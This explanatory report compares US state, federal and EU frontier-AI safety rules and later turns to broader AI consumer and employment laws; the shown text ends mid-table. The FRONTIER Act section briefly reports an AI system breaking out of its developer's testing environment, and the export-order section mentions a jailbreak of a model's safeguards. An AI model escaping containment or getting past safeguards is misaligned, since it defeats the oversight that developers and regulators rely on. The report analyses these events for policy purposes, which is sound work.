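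SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them each month on the investigation of their report. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

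Legislators narrowed SB 53 considerably in its last months in response to opposition. They dropped protection for contractors, which SB 1047 had also offered, and added an exception for false statements that developers make reasonably and in good faith. They also removed yearly outside audits. Under an earlier draft, the audits would not have started until 2030, because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the committee's *SB 53* analysis. Anthropic supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represent technology companies, opposed it, though the committee noted that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions after the final amendments.

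### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. According to CSIS, an early version required outside evaluation, protected whistleblowers and barred developers from deploying high-risk models, but legislators removed all three provisions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December but objected that, as drafted, it would place broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she and the legislature agreed to align the act with California's law. She signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

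The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) repeats much of SB 53 word for word, including its definition of catastrophic risk and its list of subjects that a developer's framework must cover. Some of the changes are small but could matter. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and the department can make rules. A developer that wants to report on its internal use less often than every three months needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to inform the state in writing.

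New York also requires developers to report incidents sooner, within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. As in California, the deadline is 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The amended act exempts academic institutions and applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It has no whistleblower protection of its own, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity because such protection costs little and can reveal dangers early.

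Illinois went further than both states. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the law as modelled largely on SB 53 and RAISE. Large developers must publish a safety framework, update it every year, and publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or substantially modified model, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

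The Illinois law's duties start in two stages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2027, developers must file a disclosure statement with the state and comply with the whistleblower rules. The framework and audit duties begin a year later. CSIS gives the deadline for reporting incidents as 15 days, but Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, gives it as 72 hours. Both give 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

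Lawyers also disagree about how far the three states' laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized" and thinks they amount to a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models will operate in these states. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The laws are largely harmonized on the framework and the transparency report, which a developer could write once and use in all three states with small changes. They differ more on incident reports, which go to a different agency in each state and may have different deadlines, and on the audit, which only Illinois requires.

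### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The wording is broad, and legislators left the details to a code of practice because the technology was so new. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that signs commits to the measures in its safety and security chapter, which start with a written framework, as the American laws do.

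According to CSIS, the code goes further on testing than California and New York do. Signatories must have outside evaluators test their models unless a model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company cannot find suitable experts. Companies argued that this exceeded what the AI Act required. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

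The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. California gives 15 days to report a death unless more people are in imminent danger. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than most of the European ones. The code includes only basic whistleblower measures, as examples of a healthy risk culture. Employees in Europe rely mainly on a separate EU directive, which is already strict.

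The table compares the code with the four American texts. An audit checks whether a company has followed the rules, while an outside evaluation tests the model.

| Text | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Deadline for reporting incidents | Whistleblower protection | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Before training; redacted copy published | Before release or other use; no release if the risk is unreasonable | 72 hours | Employees and contractors | Every year from 2026 |
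| SB 53 (California) | Published and followed; reviewed every year | By the developer's own method; summary published with each new model | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Employees who work on these risks | None |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | As in SB 53, but "in detail" | As in SB 53 | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | None | None |
| SB 315 (Illinois, in stages from January 2027) | Published; updated every year | Summary required for new models | 15 days according to CSIS, 72 hours according to Carahsoft; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Yes | Every year from 2028 |
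| EU code (for signatories) | Published, possibly as a summary | Covers societal risks too; includes outside evaluation, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Mainly through a separate directive | Outside evaluation of models instead |

### One threshold, from company policy to law

A model crosses Anthropic's weapons threshold if it could "significantly help" people who have a basic science education. Under a scaling policy, crossing a threshold like this triggers stronger safeguards and can require a pause.

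SB 1047 would have let developers set their own thresholds but barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, regardless of those thresholds.

SB 53 requires a developer to describe, among other things, how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. Anthropic could copy its threshold into its framework unchanged, and a rival could write a looser one, because the law does not specify how much help is too much, which tests to use or which safeguards must follow. It also does not mention stopping. A few companies' policies already have no thresholds, and a developer might even be able to write in its framework that it uses none, if the committee's "whether and how" is a fair reading of the law.

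In return, the law gave the promise legal force, and it bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they keep that promise. It also ties every developer's thresholds to the same definition of catastrophe. A developer that loosens a threshold must publicly justify the change, but the text does not require it to do so first. On a plain reading, it could release a model under the new threshold and give its reasons several weeks later.

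New York's wording may make vague thresholds harder to defend. Regulators with rulemaking power could decide that a sentence about "significant" help does not describe "in detail" how a developer handles the matter. They have not had the chance because the amended act is not yet in force.

Signatories to the European code also sort risks into tiers and decide in which tiers the risk is acceptable. A capability threshold marks the point at which a model can do something dangerous. A decision about acceptability also considers safeguards, so a very capable model might pass if its safeguards are good enough. This resembles the intolerable-risk thresholds of the Seoul commitments. Signatories also commit to proceeding with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This restores the consequence that SB 53 left out, although the developer still makes the first judgement of what is acceptable.

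### Agreement on method, disagreement on scope

CSIS compared nine frameworks as they stood in June 2026: the four American texts in the table, pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's 2025 transparency proposal. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted or summarised version, assess their models' risks and take measures to reduce them. Anthropic's proposal is the only one without security measures such as protecting model weights, which CSIS found surprising. Only the RAISE Act and the Seoul commitments lack whistleblower protection.

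The frameworks differ much more in what they cover. Most bind only developers, but Illinois also puts duties on auditors, who must report any violations they find and may face penalties. CSIS worries that this could discourage independent researchers from auditing. The frameworks also use different measures of size to decide which models and companies they cover.

The American and European rules also cover different risks. Every American bill covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. SB 53 added loss of control over a model, and New York, Illinois and Massachusetts followed. The EU code adds societal risks, and the EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to the environment. CSIS concludes that the European rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law. A developer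 that sells in both markets can therefore organise its framework in much the same way for each, but has to assess and report more for Europe.

The nine documents agree on method, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the method works than nine independent findings would be. New York rewrote its act to match California's, Illinois borrowed from both, and the Massachusetts bill takes the same approach. CSIS included Anthropic's proposal because the company had written it to inform these debates.

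CSIS attributes the similarity to what it calls coevolution. It rejects the idea that American states imported European rules, because governments and companies worked on all these texts at about the same time, between autumn 2023 and 2025, and often consulted the same people. Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and began work on the EU code shortly after the veto. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped write the California report and was vice chair of the EU code's working group on transparency. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and many campaign groups, some of which shared funders, commented on both American and European texts. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a compute threshold that most of the state bills still use and that EU negotiators took as a benchmark.

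These connections show that the drafters could have influenced one another, but not who persuaded whom to change a particular clause. Some evidence is more direct. The findings in SB 53 and the clause accepting system cards show that California borrowed from companies, while the compliance framework Anthropic wrote to satisfy SB 53 shows influence in the other direction. CSIS cites a 2025 study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which found that several companies' published frameworks largely matched the EU code's safety measures. That match could reflect influence in either direction.

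Companies also influenced these laws by opposing parts of them. CSIS found that state bills tended to lose their most controversial provisions before adoption, and that the milder final version of SB 53 became the model for others. It calls this a possible "lock-in effect". Illinois is a partial exception, since it kept the yearly audit that California had dropped. The model reached Congress in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft with the same core duties.

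Companies pledged in Seoul not to deploy a model with intolerable risks. SB 1047 and the early version of the RAISE Act would have made this pledge a legal duty, but neither provision became law.

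## The case for binding standards and a power to block

Some people who work on AI policy want that duty in law. They agree with Anthropic's 2024 essay that regulation should focus on the largest developers and the worst risks. But they don't think each developer should decide for itself how much risk is acceptable, and they want a public authority to be able to block a dangerous model. Anthropic moved to this position in June 2026.

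### Early arguments against self-regulation

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) made this argument in July 2023, two months before METR proposed scaling policies. Staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped write it, along with academics and think-tank researchers. The paper describes three difficulties with frontier models: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and capabilities spread quickly once other people copy, steal or download a model.

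The group called self-regulation an important first step, but thought governments would have to help create standards and make sure developers met them. Competition is part of the reason, since a developer bears the losses from delaying a release, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a careless one. The group proposed official safety standards, registration and reporting duties, and enforcement powers, possibly including the licensing of frontier models.

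Siméon Campos, who founded the non-profit SaferAI, criticised scaling policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (October 2023). In established risk management, he argued, an organisation first decides the highest likelihood it will tolerate for a harm of a given severity, then reduces the risk below that limit. Anthropic's policy set out which capabilities would trigger which safeguards, but not how small the remaining chance of a catastrophe had to be.

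Suppose two developers apply identical safeguards to a model that could help someone make a pathogen. One believes the safeguards leave a one-in-a-hundred chance of a catastrophe each year, and the other believes the chance is one in a million. Both have followed their scaling policies, and neither has had to tell anyone its estimate.

Engineers can set numerical limits for aircraft parts because they have long records of failures. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, so a numerical limit would rest on disputed estimates. But Campos's criticism doesn't depend on precise numbers. If the law sets no limit, a company that releases a powerful model decides how much risk the public will bear.

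### Why Anthropic stopped relying on transparency

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why his company now wanted more than transparency. He first defended its earlier position that detailed legislation written before the risks were clear could easily have imposed pointless requirements and missed the largest dangers.

Amodei had seen this happen with Anthropic's own scaling policy. When the company gave itself a rigid list of requirements for future models, he wrote, unimportant ones were likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list. He gave this as the reason for his mixed feelings about SB 1047.

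Amodei had wanted transparency rules to produce evidence that legislators could later use to target specific risks. By June 2026 he thought that evidence had arrived, mainly from Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary page with the same title as the essay, this model had discovered thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Amodei concluded that AI models had become tools of national strategic importance. He believed biological risks might soon follow, and serious risks from models acting on their own might come not long after.

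Amodei compared frontier models to cars, drugs and especially aircraft, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if designed badly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires aircraft to pass technical tests. He wanted similar tests for frontier models, and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any model that failed. He thought later models might need stricter rules, closer to those for nuclear materials, but advised against writing such rules into law yet.

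The evidence for this change is stronger for cyberattacks, where Mythos Preview gave lawmakers a concrete reason to worry, than for biology and loss of control, where Amodei mostly offered predictions. His warning about rigid lists still applies, since a law that prescribed particular tests in 2026 could go out of date just as Anthropic's lists had. Anthropic tries to avoid this in its proposal by naming the dangers in law and letting developers and outside evaluators choose the tests.

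### Anthropic's framework, step by step

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework alongside the essay. The framework focuses on four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that escape human control, and the automation of research and development. Anthropic included the last because AI that speeds up research in key areas could make the other three risks worse.

A developer would test its models for each risk. As in Anthropic's 2025 proposal, it would also publish a safety framework and system cards, and certify its own compliance to a government agency every year.

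At least every six months, the developer would publish a risk report covering all its models together, including any it used only internally that were substantially riskier than those it sold. The report would describe what the models could do, how someone might cause harm with them, and what the developer had done about it, and then estimate the remaining risk. Under Anthropic's demanding test, a member of the public who read the report should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to that of someone with all the developer's information.

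This comes closer to what Campos wanted, because a developer would have to state how much risk remained after its safeguards. But the framework sets no numerical limit.

Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, have access to the developer's most capable models, and publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims. Anthropic worried that developers would shop around for lenient evaluators. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign the best ones to developers at random.

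Anthropic then described how an agency could stop a dangerous model, though it offered this part as a set of options. The agency would read the reports and reviews and look for one of four violations:

1. The developer had not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
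4. The developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

The agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer had corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could seek limits on the use of models already on the market.

Anthropic suggested several ways to prevent abuse of this power. Lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for every remedy. In emergencies, it could impose temporary measures that would lapse unless a court upheld them. Lawmakers could also allow the agency to act only on the four listed violations, and not on its own opinion of a model's risk. They could require it to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and give developers a fast route to judicial review.

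If lawmakers adopted all these limits, an agency that believed a model was dangerous could do nothing once the developer had filed its reports and a qualified evaluator had judged the risk acceptable. This would protect developers from political pressure, but the public would depend on the evaluators' judgement, and Anthropic conceded that a mature evaluation profession did not yet exist.

The framework is also less strict about timing than the comparison with aircraft suggests. A developer must engage an evaluator regularly, but need not wait for the evaluator's verdict before each release. An agency might therefore learn that a model was too dangerous only after millions of people had started using it. A model that can find software vulnerabilities could cause serious harm within a few weeks.

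In *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), a commentary for Fudan University, Yao Xu and Guo Borui questioned Anthropic's motives. They argued that mandatory testing would cost Anthropic little, because it already did such testing, but would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers. The compute and money thresholds in Anthropic's framework would exempt most of those groups. The criticism is stronger for large rivals that have invested less in testing, although the law is also meant to make such companies spend more on it.

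### OpenAI's proposal: mandatory tests without a veto

OpenAI had published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), about a week earlier. The plan proposed that Congress turn the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national framework and add to them. Large developers would have to evaluate severe risks, secure their model weights and hire an outside auditor every year.

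The main addition was a mandatory government evaluation of the most capable models before their public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models, would carry out these evaluations once it had more money, staff and secure computers. It would examine each model's capabilities and safeguards and could recommend changes, but could not "approve or block" the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

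CAISI would also have a deadline. If it missed the deadline, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The one consequence OpenAI proposed for skipping the test was that federal agencies should not use frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation.

OpenAI's plan would have the government test a model before its public release, but nobody could stop the release if the results were alarming. Anthropic's plan would let the government stop a model, but would not guarantee that anyone outside the company had tested it first. A law that required outside testing and let the government block a release would come closer to the FAA's role than either plan.

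OpenAI's blueprint would not give CAISI a veto, partly because OpenAI thought the agency was not ready and wanted it to build expertise and credibility and take on new responsibilities gradually. This is a reasonable argument for delaying a veto, but a weaker one for ruling it out. The blueprint also starts from the principle that democratic governments should determine the safeguards for AI, which fits poorly with letting the developer decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

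In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on the blueprint, Khan (2026) pointed out that the test would bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep up with their releases. Khan also noted that OpenAI had not defined "severe risk", although several of its proposed duties depend on the term, and that there was no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's contribution to its own development. The lack of agreed measures also affects Anthropic's plan, because an evaluator who cannot measure loss of control will struggle to say whether the risk is "significant".

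### The FRONTIER Act's standard

When Anthropic published its framework, it said that neither existing law nor the proposals then before Congress gave the government enough power to block a model. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill that would let the government block a model in emergencies. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, linked the bill to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

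The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, adds duties as developers get larger. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new or substantially modified model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, have an outside auditor check their compliance every year, and regularly send the department a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their framework and safeguards were good enough.

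Two provisions in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives go beyond the state laws, which rely on companies' own standards. Under the first, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Developers would still choose the risk thresholds in their frameworks, and it is unclear whether the Under Secretary could reject a threshold as too loose. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority "narrow".

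The other provision sets a standard for verifiers to apply, which the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if its safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is.

This is a different kind of standard from the fixed limit that Campos had in mind. Suppose a model will probably bring benefits worth $100 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the model passes the bill's test. It would fail a rule that capped the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand. The bill's standard also becomes more permissive as models become more useful, because larger benefits can justify larger risks.

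Weighing benefits has some merit, since a model that helps prevent pandemics might save more lives than it endangers. But the bill does not explain how to value a death, whose benefits count, or who should estimate those benefits. Developers know the most about their models' commercial prospects, but they also have an incentive to be optimistic.

A very large developer could also fall short of the standard without breaking the law. The verifier would report the weakness and recommend corrections, and the developer would have to reply within fourteen days. The bill allows penalties against such a developer only for listed violations, such as denying the verifier access, and the list does not include inadequate safeguards. The Commerce Department would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, but the bill leaves unclear whether those rules could bind developers or only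 verifiers. Unless they bind developers, the government could stop an inadequately protected model only by finding that it posed an "imminent" catastrophic risk.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after such a finding. The order could cover the model's development and internal use as well as its release, whereas the remedies in Anthropic's framework concern deployed models and future releases. The order could apply to the whole model or only to particular users, purposes or means of access. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

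The Secretary would begin with a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step and give written reasons if the danger was too close to wait. The order would have to describe what created the risk, what the developer must stop doing, and what would lead the Secretary to lift it. It would last at most 45 days, and the Secretary could not issue a similar one unless the facts were materially different.

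The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to hold it and reach a decision within another thirty. The Secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. To extend the restrictions, the Secretary would have to make a full written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed only on fresh findings. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. Violators would face fines, and wilful violators could go to prison.

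A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. But no court could review a provisional order until a final order was issued, unless the developer was challenging the law's constitutionality.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, which can be present today even if the disaster is years away. Read literally, the definition would let the Secretary act against almost any model that carried a serious risk. A court might give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, but it could do so only after a final order.

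### The June 2026 access order

The main objection to all these powers is that officials may use them arbitrarily, or to reward some companies and punish others. A real case arose on 12 June 2026, within days of Anthropic publishing its framework.

At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the government about two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 lacked some of these and went to a smaller group. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, reports that the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to require permission before any foreign national could use either one. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off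 both models for everyone.

A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Congress had passed no law setting out when the government may withdraw such a model or what officials must prove to do so.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models could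 find them without a jailbreak. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases.

That account comes from a company with a lot of money at stake. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (2026) reported that the jailbreak finding came from Amazon, and that the government believed the jailbreak gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos. The government did not make a detailed public case for the order, and Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that many AI and security specialists could not tell what made these two models uniquely risky. Outsiders therefore had little basis for judging whether the order had prevented harm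 or was a mistake.

Commerce eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the rest four days later. In a letter that Ghaffary and Eastland describe, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had pledged to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future ones. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time for designating it a supply-chain risk, which made it easier to suspect that politics had played a part. But officials also pressed OpenAI, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. OpenAI objected to using such a process in the long term.

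### Whether a statute would confine the power

Even after this episode, Anthropic repeated that the government should have the power to block models, under a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The episode supports part of that position. Officials restricted one company's models and slowed another's release without a statute on frontier AI. If no statute is passed, the government could still intervene, and companies would have to negotiate with officials case by case.

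The strictest version of Anthropic's framework would probably have prevented the order. By the company's account, it had committed none of the four violations, and the framework would not have let the agency act on its own view of the jailbreak. But if Amazon had found something truly dangerous, officials would still have had to wait for the developer or an evaluator to confirm the risk, unless lawmakers had written an exception for emergencies.

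The FRONTIER Act would have allowed a faster response and required better reasons. Lutnick would have had to describe the danger, state what Anthropic could do to end the restrictions, and inform Congress within three days. Anthropic could have demanded the evidence at a hearing. If the jailbreak exposed only minor flaws, Lutnick would also have struggled to connect it to a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

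Yet the restrictions lasted only eighteen days, well within the 45-day limit for a provisional order. The Secretary could have imposed and lifted them without issuing a final order, so Anthropic could not have challenged the decision itself in court. He would have had to publish the decision to rescind the original order, but not the order itself. Eighteen days offline may be costly enough for a company selling a new model that it accepts conditions a court would not have upheld. Allowing a judge to review provisional orders within a few days would reduce this pressure and still let the government act first.

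The bill also tries to stop officials from using other laws to avoid its safeguards. Emergency orders would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other action taken substantially on that ground. But this protection depends on the government's reason for acting. Officials could argue that the clause did not apply because they were restricting foreign access to protect a military advantage, or because the security risk was too small to count as catastrophic. If they sent a letter as vague as the one Anthropic received, a court would first have to work out their reason. Congress could narrow this gap by requiring officials to state their grounds whenever they restrict a frontier model under any law.

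## The case for broad rules

Consumer groups, unions and privacy advocates want the law to also protect people such as a job applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects. A power to suspend dangerous models would not help that applicant. These groups don't deny that AI might help someone build a weapon, but they object that a law confined to such dangers would not cover harms that people already suffer, or the employers, lenders and landlords who cause many of them.

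### What a frontier law leaves out

In June 2026 these groups had a federal proposal to argue against, the Great American AI Act. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had published it as a 269-page discussion draft, and it later became the FRONTIER Act. The draft's binding duties fell mainly on large frontier developers, and it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models.

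Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) lists issues the draft bill did not address: discrimination in hiring and housing, consumer fraud, harm to young people's mental health, AI companions, deepfakes, and the market power of a few technology companies. J.B. Branch, the consumer group's AI policy counsel, did not trust the promise of later safeguards because Congress had already failed to pass meaningful laws on children's online safety and consumer data.

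Unions focus on AI's effects in the workplace. In a letter to the Senate, the AFL-CIO (2025), the largest American union federation, raised worker surveillance, firing by algorithm and automated manipulation of wages. Its president, Shuler (2025), later urged policymakers to follow the federation's principles, which include privacy, accountability, training and civil rights. Tech Times (2026) reported that the AFL-CIO answered the June draft with a "hard no".

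That spring, the federation had set out what it wanted instead in a joint letter to Congress, published by the Economic Policy Institute as *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). According to the letter, employers have for years used automated systems in ways that harm workers, AI is making this worse, and workers have too little bargaining power to resist. The signatories wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed. They included Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns mainly on catastrophic risk, so some who worry about that risk also support broad rules.

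The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) approaches the subject through personal data. In *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, Fitzgerald gave Congress the example of grocery stores that set personalized prices. Keith reported that EPIC's director, Alan Butler, told a panel in December 2026 that Congress should match the strongest state protections.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, signed Demand Progress' letter to congressional leaders, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), along with Public Citizen and more than a hundred others. The letter cites chatbots that held sexualized conversations with children, deepfakes of women and girls, and biased decisions in hiring and medicine. Its sources on bias include a 2018 news report about a recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped because it disadvantaged women, and a 2019 study of a racially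 biased algorithm used to manage patients' care.

Both examples are older than ChatGPT, so they are poor evidence of how often today's tools discriminate. They do show that a training-compute threshold can exclude systems that could affect many people. Neither system came anywhere near the 10^26 operations at which SB 53 begins to apply.

Although discrimination is already illegal, whether a manager or a machine does it, a rejected applicant has to suspect it before complaining, and usually sees neither the tool nor the other candidates' scores. Broad AI laws are meant to give applicants that information. Some also require companies to look for discrimination before anyone complains.

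### Three laws on the use of AI

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, lending, education and public benefits, and treats most AI systems built for them as high-risk. Most duties fall on the company that develops the system. Before selling a recruitment tool, the developer must set up a process for managing its risks, check its training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and document how the tool works. It must also design the tool to keep logs and to let people oversee it. The developer certifies its own compliance, without approval from an outside body.

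An employer that uses the tool must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep the logs, and tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. Public bodies, and private deployers such as banks that score borrowers, must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using their systems, but most private employers need not. Anyone significantly harmed by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

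Colorado's 2024 law resembled the EU's rules. It covered "high-risk" systems used in important decisions about people, and it mainly required companies to protect those people from algorithmic discrimination. According to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026), deployers would have had to run a risk-management programme and carry out impact assessments, which are written studies of how a system might harm the people it is used to judge. Developers would have had to publish an inventory of the relevant systems. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* adds that a developer who discovered a discrimination risk would have had 90 days to tell its customers and the attorney general.

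The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, home, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people.

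Under the new law, developers must tell deployers what a tool is for, what kinds of data trained it, what its known limits are and how to use it properly. Deployers must disclose that they use the tool, though a prominent public notice is enough. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has thirty days to describe the decision and the tool's part in it in plain language. The person can then ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the kinds and sources of personal data it used. They can also have factual errors corrected and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", ask a human to reconsider the decision.

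The law defines human review fairly strictly. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available primary evidence, and not simply default to the tool's output. But an employer with thousands of applicants may be able to use the words "commercially reasonable" to refuse most requests. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, and until 2030 must usually give a company sixty days to correct a violation first. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

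Connecticut's SB 5, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), is broad in a different way, with 74 pages of separate rules, each for a particular product or harm. Companies that offer AI companions must have a protocol for detecting signs of suicide risk and referring the user to help. For users under 18, they must also take measures to prevent romantic or sexual exchanges and to stop the companion from feigning loneliness when the user tries to leave. Developers of general-purpose models must make synthetic images, audio and video detectable, according to Holland & Knight (2026). *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (Scace, 2026) explains that since October 2026, employers announcing mass layoffs have had to tell the state whether AI or another technological change was the cause.

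Connecticut requires employers to give written notice before a hiring or other employment decision that uses an automated tool. The notice must name the tool, explain its purpose, list the kinds and sources of personal data it will analyse, and say how it will assess that data. This duty applies to tools that employers deploy from October 2027. Under a provision that took effect in October 2026, an employer accused of discrimination can no longer cite its use of the tool as a defence. A court may consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias, how well it did so, and what it did about the results.

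### A rejected applicant and a pathogen

Suppose a software company builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model and sells it to employers. The tool gives lower scores to applicants over fifty, and an employer using it rejects a 58-year-old. Someone else uses the same model to design a pathogen. The table shows how each law, as written, would apply to both cases. It includes provisions that are not yet in force and Colorado's repealed law.

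| Law | The rejected applicant | The pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The tool's developer checks for bias before sale; the employer oversees the tool; the applicant can demand an explanation | Separate rules require the developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk |
| Colorado, 2024 law (repealed) | The employer assesses the tool's impact and takes care to prevent discrimination | Nothing |
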